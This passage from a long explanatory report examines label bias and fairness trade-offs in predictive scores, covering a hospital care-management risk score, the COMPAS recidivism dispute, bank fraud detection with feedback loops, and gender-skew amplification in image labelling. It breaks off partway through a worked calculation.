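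The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to rank patients, assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

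Researchers who audit commercial software usually see only its outputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues also had the inputs, the quantity the software predicts and the patients' later medical records. They studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, which gave 88,080 and 11,929 patient-years respectively. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which list age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

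### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions in a patient's records. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, which reflects blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that these two differences imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

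To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated removing the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score. They replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which a real score has to predict, so a retrained score could not be expected to reach 46.5%.

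An audit of selection rates alone would have missed the problem. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the patient-years but 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the score selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. But Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and the gap in selection rates was far too small to reflect this. In the simulation, the rates are about 11.7% for Black patients and 1.8% for White patients.

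### Why the score passed a test against cost

The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. It did this well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group, and by that test this score showed almost no bias.

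But Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 per year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had fewer planned operations in hospital and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, such as poor transport, too little time for appointments because of work or childcare, and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when assigned a Black doctor.

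As a simplified example, suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, who gets less treatment for it. The program is meant for people with at least four conditions, and the hospital admits everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more. The software predicts cost perfectly. A White patient with four conditions gets in, but a Black patient with four conditions costs $6,400 and would need a fifth to be admitted. If 100 people in each group have at least four conditions, and 40 of the Black patients have exactly four, the program admits all 100 of the White patients and 60 of the Black patients.

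| Who should get in, according to the test | White patients admitted | Black patients admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who costs at least $8,000 | 100 of 100 | 60 of 60 |
| Everyone with at least four conditions | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The software makes the same decisions in both rows. It has no performance bias when tested against cost, because the 40 Black patients it leaves out count as correct rejections, but it has an equal opportunity gap of 40 points when tested against illness. Testing against cost does not reveal the error in the training label because the test contains the same error. Better cost prediction would not help, since the software already predicts cost perfectly.

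The industry's own comparisons had the same flaw. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

### What changed when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, which did not use race and differed only in the label. The labels were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. For each model, the table shows what share of all costs and conditions belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and how many of those patients were Black.

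| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the other two. A hospital could have defended any of the three as a measure of who would benefit. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last, so a developer who compared only the models' predictive quality would have had little warning of how much the choice of label mattered.

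Doctors did little to correct for the score's bias. They enrolled patients in 1.3% of patient-years, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions would have given 26.9% within the same score bands and 29.2% without using the original score.

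Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. In those data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the patients, inputs or training method. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers continued to work with the company, unpaid, to improve a future version of the score.

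The researchers did not name the company. According to Government Technology, the product was Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group. On the day the study came out, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the group's chief executive, demanding that the company prove the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but the complaint was about illness, not cost. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company also said that the score was only one of many pieces of information. Doctors did have other information about the patients referred to them, but the enrolment figures suggest that it made little difference.

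### Later studies of the same case

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the bias beyond a single hospital, in a nationally representative US survey, and models trained on that survey to predict high spending had the same bias.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, reanalysed a synthetic version of the 2019 data, made up of artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the confidential ones. They asked what a developer can do when cost is the only label available. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs and another from the 128 that remained after leaving out past spending and demographic details such as race, sex and age. They then compared how well the models identified patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following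 year. At every program size, the model with fewer inputs identified more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients.

An extra input that helps a model predict its label can make it worse at predicting what the label stands for. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove when this happens for models whose predictions are linear in the input. Leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people alike on all the other inputs, a higher value of it goes with a higher label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. Their example is a model that predicts crime from arrest records. Of two people with equally many past arrests, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so adding the neighbourhood improves predictions of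 arrests and worsens predictions of crime.

Obermeyer and colleagues gave different advice in a later handbook, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. They wrote that if the target is a biased proxy, the algorithm "will be biased *regardless* of the input variables you include". The two positions are compatible. Dropping inputs reduced the damage in the synthetic data, but the model was still predicting cost.

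In the most recent reassessment, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), Modenesi, Chen and colleagues converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the actual number in 48,784 synthetic patient-years. The predictions were almost exactly right on average, at 1.35 conditions against an actual 1.36. But the score predicted 0.78 conditions too few for the third of patient-years that mostly involved high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for healthier patients.

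The gap between Black and White patients had two sources. First, the score was too low for everyone in the sickest third, which included 49% of Black patients but only 33% of White patients. Second, within that third, the score was too low by 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for White patients. Correcting the score equally for everyone in the sickest third would therefore remove only part of the gap.

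Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their label. Predicting conditions instead of cost reduced the overall gap between Black and White patients by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the model trained on conditions had no detectable gap between the sexes. The same label can thus disadvantage one racial group and favour one sex. These figures come from synthetic records, so the gaps in the hospital may differ in size.

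Finding such a problem need not take much effort. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that comparing insurance claims with clinical records, group by group, would have revealed it before anyone used the score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a statistical method could identify the least biased of the three labels using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the total. Both checks require a second measure to compare with cost.

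### Testing on fairer labels than the training data

Obermeyer and colleagues had that second measure, but most developers have only one set of labels and use it for both training and testing. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, studied how much this misleads them. They took data in which two groups do almost equally well, treated those data as fair, and damaged a copy in a known way. They then trained models on the damaged copy and tested them on both versions.

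The datasets record whether students pass a course. One covers a Portuguese class, and the other two cover Open University online courses, one in science and technology and one in social science. Male students do slightly worse in the original data, so Legast and colleagues treated them as the disadvantaged group. They also made a version of the Portuguese class data with equal numbers of male and female students and equal pass rates.

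| Dataset | Students | Boys or men | Overall pass rate | How much lower boys' or men's pass rate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese class | 649 | 41% | 85% | 5.7 points |
| Portuguese class, balanced | 532 | 50% | 81% | none |
| Online science course | 7,040 | 82% | 48% | 2.5 points |
| Online social science course | 7,632 | 12% | 49% | 2.6 points |

To create label bias, they lowered the marks of the disadvantaged group, added random noise and applied the pass mark again. The penalty was half the range of the marks multiplied by a chosen intensity from 0 to 1. If marks run from 0 to 20, an intensity of 0.2 takes 2 points off every boy's mark, so a boy with 11 points now fails a course with a pass mark of 10, unless the noise raises his mark enough to pass.

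They also created selection bias by removing disadvantaged students at random, removing mainly disadvantaged students with low marks (as when only the best-qualified women apply for a job in a male-dominated field), or removing both disadvantaged students who passed and advantaged students who failed. They trained neural networks, decision trees and random forests on each version of the data, then tried eight methods for making the results fairer.

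The wrong method often looked better when tested on the biased labels. On the science course, one method flips the model's least confident decisions, in favour of men and against women, until the selection rates match. It seemed to lower accuracy without making the model fairer when tested on the biased labels, but it was one of the two best methods on the original labels. Removing the sex column looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. Men make up 82% of that course, so this loss fits the earlier result that wrong labels for a large group harm everyone when the classifier cannot recognize the group.

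Label bias in the test data distorted accuracy and the gaps in true and false positive rates but left the selection gap unchanged. Deleting students from the test data distorted all the measures, though usually by less. For example, when the deleted students were mainly low-scoring men, the models looked fairer than they were because the remaining men scored higher on average than men overall.

Random deletion from the training data had almost no effect beyond making the dataset smaller, much as Ceccon and colleagues had found. The other two kinds of deletion did little harm on large datasets with informative inputs, unless they were extreme. When Legast and colleagues removed the most informative inputs, these two kinds of deletion made the models less fair.

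### Why the trade-off disappears

Making a classifier fairer can also make it more accurate, although many researchers assume it reduces accuracy. Several methods improved both when Legast and colleagues tested on the original labels. To see why, suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 500 real positives, but the records show only 250 of the positives in the second group.

| Classifier | Selection rates | Accuracy on the second group, recorded labels | Accuracy on the second group, true labels |
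|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the records | 0.5 and 0.25 | 100% | 75% |
| Finds every real positive | 0.5 and 0.5 | 75% | 100% |

Equal selection rates lower the second group's accuracy by 25 points when it is measured against the recorded labels, but raise it by 25 points when it is measured against the true labels. The drop is the smallest that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows, because the faulty records create a difference in base rates of 0.25 where none exists.

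Part of the result therefore comes from the choice of data. The groups' base rates differed by at most 5.7 points, so equal selection rates could reduce accuracy only slightly. Where base rates truly differ, the trade-off remains even with perfect labels. Black patients in the 2019 study were in fact sicker, and nobody proposed equal selection rates for them. But in both cases, how good a model looks depends on the test labels. The model trained on chronic conditions was the best of the three when judged by illness but the worst when judged by cost, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%.

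Which methods help also depends on what is wrong with the data. Evening out selection rates by changing labels or decisions worked well against label bias but often created new unfairness when the problem was that people were missing from the data. Giving some training cases more weight worked best for that problem. A developer who doesn't know which problem the data have could choose the wrong method and make things worse.

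### Who decides which labels are fair

Testing on fair labels requires someone to decide which labels are fair. Legast and colleagues assume that the labels in their original data are, although real data come with no such guarantee. They argue that because their experiments compare a dataset with a deliberately distorted copy, the effect of the distortion is real whether or not the original is fair. They leave the social question of what counts as fair to others. Their argument is sound for their experiments, where they added the errors themselves, but a hospital has no clean copy of its records to compare against. Legast and colleagues suggest that even in the Portuguese class, the girls' better results could be a form of historical bias.

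In the 2019 case, the program's purpose narrowed the choice of label. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the program was partly meant to save money. But studies of care management had found that it does not reduce costs overall and mainly prevents health crises that lead to very expensive treatment. This favours using avoidable costs or chronic conditions as the label. Evidence about what a program does can rule out some labels, but choosing between avoidable costs and chronic conditions also depends on whether the hospital cares more about preventing emergencies or treating long-term illness.

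A health label, like a cost label, can understate the needs of people who get less care. The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes this for diabetes. Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related characteristics, so a model that accurately predicts doctors' diagnoses will still underestimate Black patients' risk. When the outcome also included diabetes found through blood tests, the scores were too low for every group and furthest off for racial and ethnic minorities, even though the model used race as an input. The 26.3% difference in chronic conditions may therefore be an underestimate. The blood tests in the 2019 study are less affected by this problem, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

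## Risk scores and fraud detection: groups with different base rates

The hospital risk score passed a fairness test based on cost and failed one based on illness. When two groups have different base rates, a score can pass one test and fail another even if both tests use the same labels. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. US courts have used it in decisions such as whom to release before trial. Its developer, Northpointe, bases it on a survey of more than 130 questions. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The model and its training data are not public, so the debate has been about its results.

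### One table, two verdicts

ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 COMPAS scores of defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for later arrests, according to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

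| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged as medium or high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those with a new arrest rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
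| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, it had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and a classifier satisfies predictive parity if its PPV is equal across groups. The company described the gap in errors as the natural result of applying unbiased scoring rules to groups whose scores are distributed differently.

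ProPublica's answer accepted that point but called it incomplete, because a score can be useful to judges and still be unfair to defendants. The answer also confuses the two measures by mistake. It gives 45% and 23% as the shares of higher-risk Black and white defendants who were misclassified, but these are the shares of Black and white defendants without a new arrest who were rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black people and 41% of white people had no new arrest, so by that measure the error rate was slightly higher for white defendants.

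### Why the errors had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links the two sides' figures. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It has p × N real positives, and the classifier correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N real negatives gives the false positive rate:

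FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

With ProPublica's counts, this becomes:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The false positive rate is 1.9 times as high for Black defendants. The first term, the odds of a new arrest, is 1.63 times as high for them, and the true positive rate is 1.38 times as high. The middle term is 0.85 times as high, so the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed the gap.

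If base rates differ, a classifier that makes any false positives and catches any real positives cannot have the same PPV, TPR and FPR in both groups. The equation does not determine which of the three must differ. Northpointe could have kept PPV equal at 59% and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate of 23%, but the score would then have missed about 68% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28%. Moving the cutoff does not remove the conflict. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

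As in the dispute over chest X-rays, a single threshold usually gives the group with the higher base rate more false positives and fewer missed cases. For example, suppose a risk score has only two values and correctly predicts that 70% of people with the higher score and 20% of people with the lower one will reoffend. A court flags everyone with the higher score. In one group of 1,000 people, 600 have the higher score and 500 reoffend. In another group of 1,000, 300 have the higher score and 350 reoffend.

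| | Base rate | PPV | False positive rate | Share of reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.50 | 70% | 36% (180 of 500) | 16% (80 of 500) |
| Second group | 0.35 | 70% | 14% (90 of 650) | 40% (140 of 350) |

Every score in this example matches the person's true risk, but the errors follow the same pattern as in Broward County. More people in the first group score above the cutoff, including more who will not reoffend.

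Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without a cutoff. They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated within each group. For example, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 should be real positives. Real negatives should have the same average score in both groups, and so should real positives. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or it predicts every outcome perfectly.

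The reason is that a calibrated score has an average equal to the group's base rate. Let x be the average score of a group's negatives and y that of its positives. Then:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, and therefore x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, so is the left side of the second equation, which means the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. In the example, x and y are 0.38 and 0.62 in the first group but 0.27 and 0.50 in the second. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates probabilities without software.

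### How large the gaps have to be

Small gaps may be acceptable where equality is impossible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the supposedly incompatible criteria together, and argues that the theorems often overstate the practical conflict. How close a model can come depends on the base rates and on how well it predicts. Suppose that in both groups COMPAS had caught 60% of the people with a new arrest and flagged 30% of the others, roughly its overall performance. With Broward County's base rates, its PPV would have been 68% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. A court might not consider that 11-point gap small.

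Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an exact total for the gaps. It holds for any score that is calibrated over the whole population, even if not within each group:

calibration gap + error gap = mean squared error × (group's share of the positives − group's share of the negatives)

The calibration gap is the difference in outcomes between people from different groups with the same score. The error gap is the difference in scores between people from different groups with the same outcome. Each is a sum of these differences, with more weight on scores or outcomes where both groups have many people. The mean squared error measures how far the scores are from the actual outcomes.

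The identity also applies when people are divided into flagged and unflagged. In ProPublica's counts, Black people make up 66% of the defendants with a new arrest and 55% of those without one, and the mean squared error is 0.226. The total is therefore about 0.026, of which the error gap makes up 56% and the calibration gap 44%. Among people rated low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest, and this difference accounts for two thirds of the calibration gap. COMPAS therefore came closer to equality on Northpointe's chosen measure, which covers only flagged people, than on calibration as a whole.

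Elzayn and Goldin also tried several standard methods for making classifiers fairer on the COMPAS data. Methods that narrowed one gap tended to widen another, and the total grew because the predictions became less accurate. Giving a model more inputs made it more accurate and reduced the total. But the gaps have signs, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, and a small total does not prove that a score is fair.

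Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) extended the impossibility results from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist of them. They also proved that if base rates differ, removing all group information from the inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything that helps to predict the outcome.

### What the proofs do not settle

All these calculations take the recorded base rates as given, but COMPAS is meant to predict new crimes and the records contain only new arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 60% of each group reoffended, and that police caught 86% of the Black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones. The records would still show base rates of about 51% and 39%, but the true base rates would be equal, and the theorems would not rule out equal error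 rates. As with the cost of care, the label may measure the wrong thing, and the arrest records alone cannot show whether it did in Broward County.

The data also contained a plainer mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had correctly left out people without a new arrest whom it had followed for less than two years, but had kept people with a new arrest who had been in the data for just as short a time. The dataset therefore contained 998 too many people with new arrests. Leaving them out changes the figures as follows:

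| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Share of those with a new arrest rated low risk | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

Correcting the data cannot change the false positive rates, because they concern only people without a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, and the base rates still differ. But ProPublica's argument against Northpointe that the software flagged too few white defendants (35%, when 39% had a new arrest) fails. In the corrected data, the software flagged about 32% of white defendants, slightly more than the 30% with a new arrest. It flagged about 57% of Black defendants, while 43% had a new arrest, a larger excess than ProPublica reported. Northpointe's rebuttal used the same faulty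 data.

Better data would not settle whether equal PPV or equal false positive rates matter. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and equal PPV means that this does not depend on race. Defendants who will not reoffend care about their chance of being treated as dangerous, which is the same for each race when false positive rates are equal. Chouldechova calculated that when a flag leads to a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between the groups, among people who do not reoffend, is the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months in jail, that average difference is about 2.6 months in Broward County.

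Differences in age and criminal record account for only some of that gap. Among defendants without a new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. She suggests that giving up equal PPV may sometimes be best, for instance by using different cutoffs for different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation.

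The theorems also assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who decide whether to break a rule based on how the authorities will classify them and the consequences. In the model, an institution first equalizes error rates by randomly changing some decisions. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both groups break the rule equally often. Once base rates are equal, error rates and PPV can both be equal across groups. However, people from different groups may receive different penalties for the same classification. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, and leave open whether it is acceptable. The mechanism also requires people to respond predictably to penalties, which the paper assumes but does not test.

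### Fraud detection with a controlled difference in base rates

Researchers can change the fraud rate in a dataset to see how a score changes, but they cannot change how often defendants reoffend. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) varied the fraud rate in a dataset of more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large European bank. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent, mostly attempts to get credit under a stolen or invented identity. They used the first six months of data for training and the last two for testing.

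The team added an artificial column that assigned each application to group A or group B. They assigned the groups so that A's fraud rate was four times B's in one experiment and twice B's in another. They made ten versions of the data for each experiment because the random assignment could affect the results.

They trained six kinds of model: logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost and LightGBM. The last two build many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They tried 50 random settings for each kind and compared the versions that caught the most fraud. Every model used a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate applicants overall, because banks do not want to turn away more customers than that. With so little fraud, a 5% false positive rate means that at least 83% of flagged applicants are legitimate,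 even if the model catches every fraudster.

When A had four times B's fraud rate, every model the team reported results for wrongly flagged legitimate applicants from A more often than those from B, and missed a smaller share of A's fraud. The cause is the same as in the court data. If the groups are equal in size, about 80% of the fraud but only half of the legitimate applications are in A. Being in A therefore multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.6, and being in B by 0.4. Two otherwise identical applications get odds that differ by a factor of four, so it takes much less other evidence to flag the one from A. If PPV and the true positive rate were equal in the two groups, Chouldechova's equation would give false positive rates of about 8% in A and 2% in B.

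Removing the group column, or balancing the fraud rates in the training data, was enough to even out the error rates. This worked because the artificial group, unlike most real attributes, had no proxies among the other inputs.

Both error rates can also be higher for the same group. In another experiment, the two groups had equal fraud rates, but two artificial inputs made fraud easy to recognize only in B. The models wrongly flagged more of A's legitimate applicants and missed more of A's fraud. Because the base rates were equal, the gap in false positive rates had to come from the other terms of the equation, and PPV was lower for A. Removing the group column widened this gap, probably because the models could no longer learn that the two inputs were useless for A.

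Which model was fairest depended on the kind of bias. Random forests had the most even error rates when group membership was directly linked to fraud, but the most uneven and variable error rates when the link was through the two artificial inputs. Unlike the other models, logistic regression had more balanced false positive rates in the experiment with a doubled fraud rate than in the one with the artificial inputs. A bank that picked a model for its fairness on one dataset could therefore find it the least fair on another.

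Group size alone caused no gap on average, even when one group made up only 1% of the applications, but individual models could be quite unfair to either group. The two-month test set contains roughly 125,000 applications, so a group that makes up 1% of them has only about a dozen frauds, and detecting a few more or fewer changes its error rate considerably.

The size of the gap is also hard to predict from base rates. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) released artificial datasets modelled on real account applications and trained 100 LightGBM models on each. In the main dataset, the fraud rate was 1.8% for applicants over 50 and 0.9% for younger ones, and the best models flagged legitimate older applicants more than three times as often. The gap was about the same in a version with equal group sizes and fraud rates of 1.9% and 0.4%, which surprised the researchers.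 The first term of Chouldechova's equation alone would make the false positive rate for older applicants twice as high in the main dataset and almost five times as high in the other. Differences in PPV and in the share of fraud caught must have widened the gap in the first case and narrowed it in the second.

The reason for the higher fraud rate among older applicants also matters for fairness. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters pretend to be older because banks give older customers more credit. If so, fraud by people posing as older puts legitimate older applicants at a disadvantage.

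### When decisions become training data

A bank that rejects an application never learns whether it was fraudulent. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a classifier's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. The bank can leave rejected applications out of its next training set, which then represents only the kind of people it accepted, or it can record them all as fraud. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues simulated the second choice by relabelling some of group A's legitimate applications as fraud in the training data, until A appeared to have twice B's fraud rate. Half of A's fraud labels were then false. The models flagged A's legitimate applicants disproportionately, and the disparity was larger than when A's fraud rate really was twice as high.

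The opposite error made the models look fairer. When group A really had twice the fraud rate and the team relabelled enough of its fraud as legitimate to hide the difference, false positive rates and missed fraud tended to even out between the groups.

In a companion study, *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), the wrong labels came from the classifiers themselves. The team trained LightGBM models on the bank's data in four rounds, moving forward a month each time. The training data for each new model labelled as fraud every application that an earlier model had flagged, correctly or not. Fraud that earlier models had missed was also labelled as fraud, because the bank eventually discovers it. In each round, the team set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% by these labels, then measured the real rate against the true labels.

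The real false positive rate for the older group rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last, and the gap between the older and younger groups widened. A developer who relied on the bank's records would not have noticed either change, because the records counted the wrongly blocked applicants as fraudsters the model had caught.

Errors can build up when a fraud model is trained on an earlier model's flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and the first model flags 60 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 legitimate ones, which is 495. If all the flagged applications are recorded as fraud, and the 40 missed frauds are discovered later, the records will contain 595 frauds, 495 of them false. If the next model flags all 595, and the developer again allows it to flag 5% of the applications recorded as legitimate, it will flag another 470 legitimate ones. Its real false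 positive rate is then almost 10%, but its measured rate is still 5%. Any group that the first model flagged too often will have more of the false fraud labels, so the second model will be more likely to flag its members.

The team tried two remedies. They set a separate threshold for each group to equalize the recorded false positive rates, but the real gap still tended to widen because the records were wrong. They also dropped the oldest training data, which seemed to bring the measured rate closer to the real one but also seemed to widen the gap between the groups.

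Fraudsters' reactions also change the data. In a second experiment, the team added two inputs that made one group's fraud easier to detect during training but were useless in the test data, as if fraudsters had learned to get around them. The best models relied so heavily on these inputs that they caught less fraud and were less fair than models trained without them.

A bank learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness over time. Its method trains a second model to predict the missing outcomes, then splits the true gap between groups into a part the bank can observe and a part that comes from the second model's errors. In partly simulated environments, a learning algorithm built on this method did about as well, in both fairness and performance,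 as one with access to every true outcome.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) takes a more cautious approach in a simulation where lending decisions also change people's credit scores. It sets upper and lower limits on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and prepares for the worst case between them. After 400 rounds of training, the upper limit for rejected applicants averaged about 0.24 and the lower limit about 0.16. Because these applicants have no repayment records, the data don't show where between the limits their true chances of repaying fall.

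## Image labelling: predictions more skewed than the training data

In the bank simulation, the labels grew more skewed because each fraud model was trained on the mistakes of earlier ones. A classifier can also exaggerate a skew after a single round of training on correct labels. This is called bias amplification, and much of the early evidence for it came from software that labels photographs of people.

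### Who is cooking

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used imSitu, a collection of photos labelled with an activity and the people and things involved in it. In a photo of someone cooking, for example, the person cooking is labelled as the agent. The team dropped activities that do not centre on people, such as wagging, which left 212 activities and about 60,000 photos. Their model chose the activity and the agent together, so a photo that looked like cooking could get a higher score for a female agent, and vice versa.

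For each activity, the team computed men's share of the agents labelled as a man or a woman, once for the training labels and once for the model's predictions on new photos. An activity's amplification is how much larger the majority sex's share is in the predictions than in the labels. The table gives three examples, converted to women's share.

| Activity | Women's share in the training labels | Women's share in the predictions |
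|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 67% | 84% |
| Serving | 60% | 88% |
| Tuning | 12% | 0% |

These cases are unusual. The average amplification was 5.0 points on one set of new photos and 4.2 on another, and only 46% of activities showed any. The average was higher, at 7.2 points, for activities where one sex made up more than 70% of the agents in the training labels. A second experiment measured how often 66 types of object appeared with men and with women in COCO, a collection of everyday photos. The average amplification was 3.6 points, and two thirds of the objects showed some.

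Shah and colleagues illustrate the effect with different figures. They write that 58% of imSitu captions involving a person in a kitchen mention women, and that trained models predict women 63% of the time. They credit the second figure to Zhao and colleagues, whose paper contains neither number. The closest example in that paper is cooking, where the rise was 17 points, compared with 5 for the kitchen figures. A 5-point rise is closer to the average across activities than to the most quoted example.

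### Why the most accurate guess exaggerates the skew

The kitchen figures are still a good example, because a simple rule reproduces them. Suppose there are 10,000 kitchen photos, 5,800 of women and 4,200 of men. In 88% of the photos, the person's sex is clear and the classifier labels it correctly. In the other 1,200, the person is turned away or mostly hidden, and nothing in the picture indicates their sex. Women make up 58% of these photos too.

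The classifier must still answer. If it says "woman" for a fraction q of the unclear photos, chosen at random, the share of them it gets right is

0.58 × q + 0.42 × (1 − q) = 0.42 + 0.16 × q

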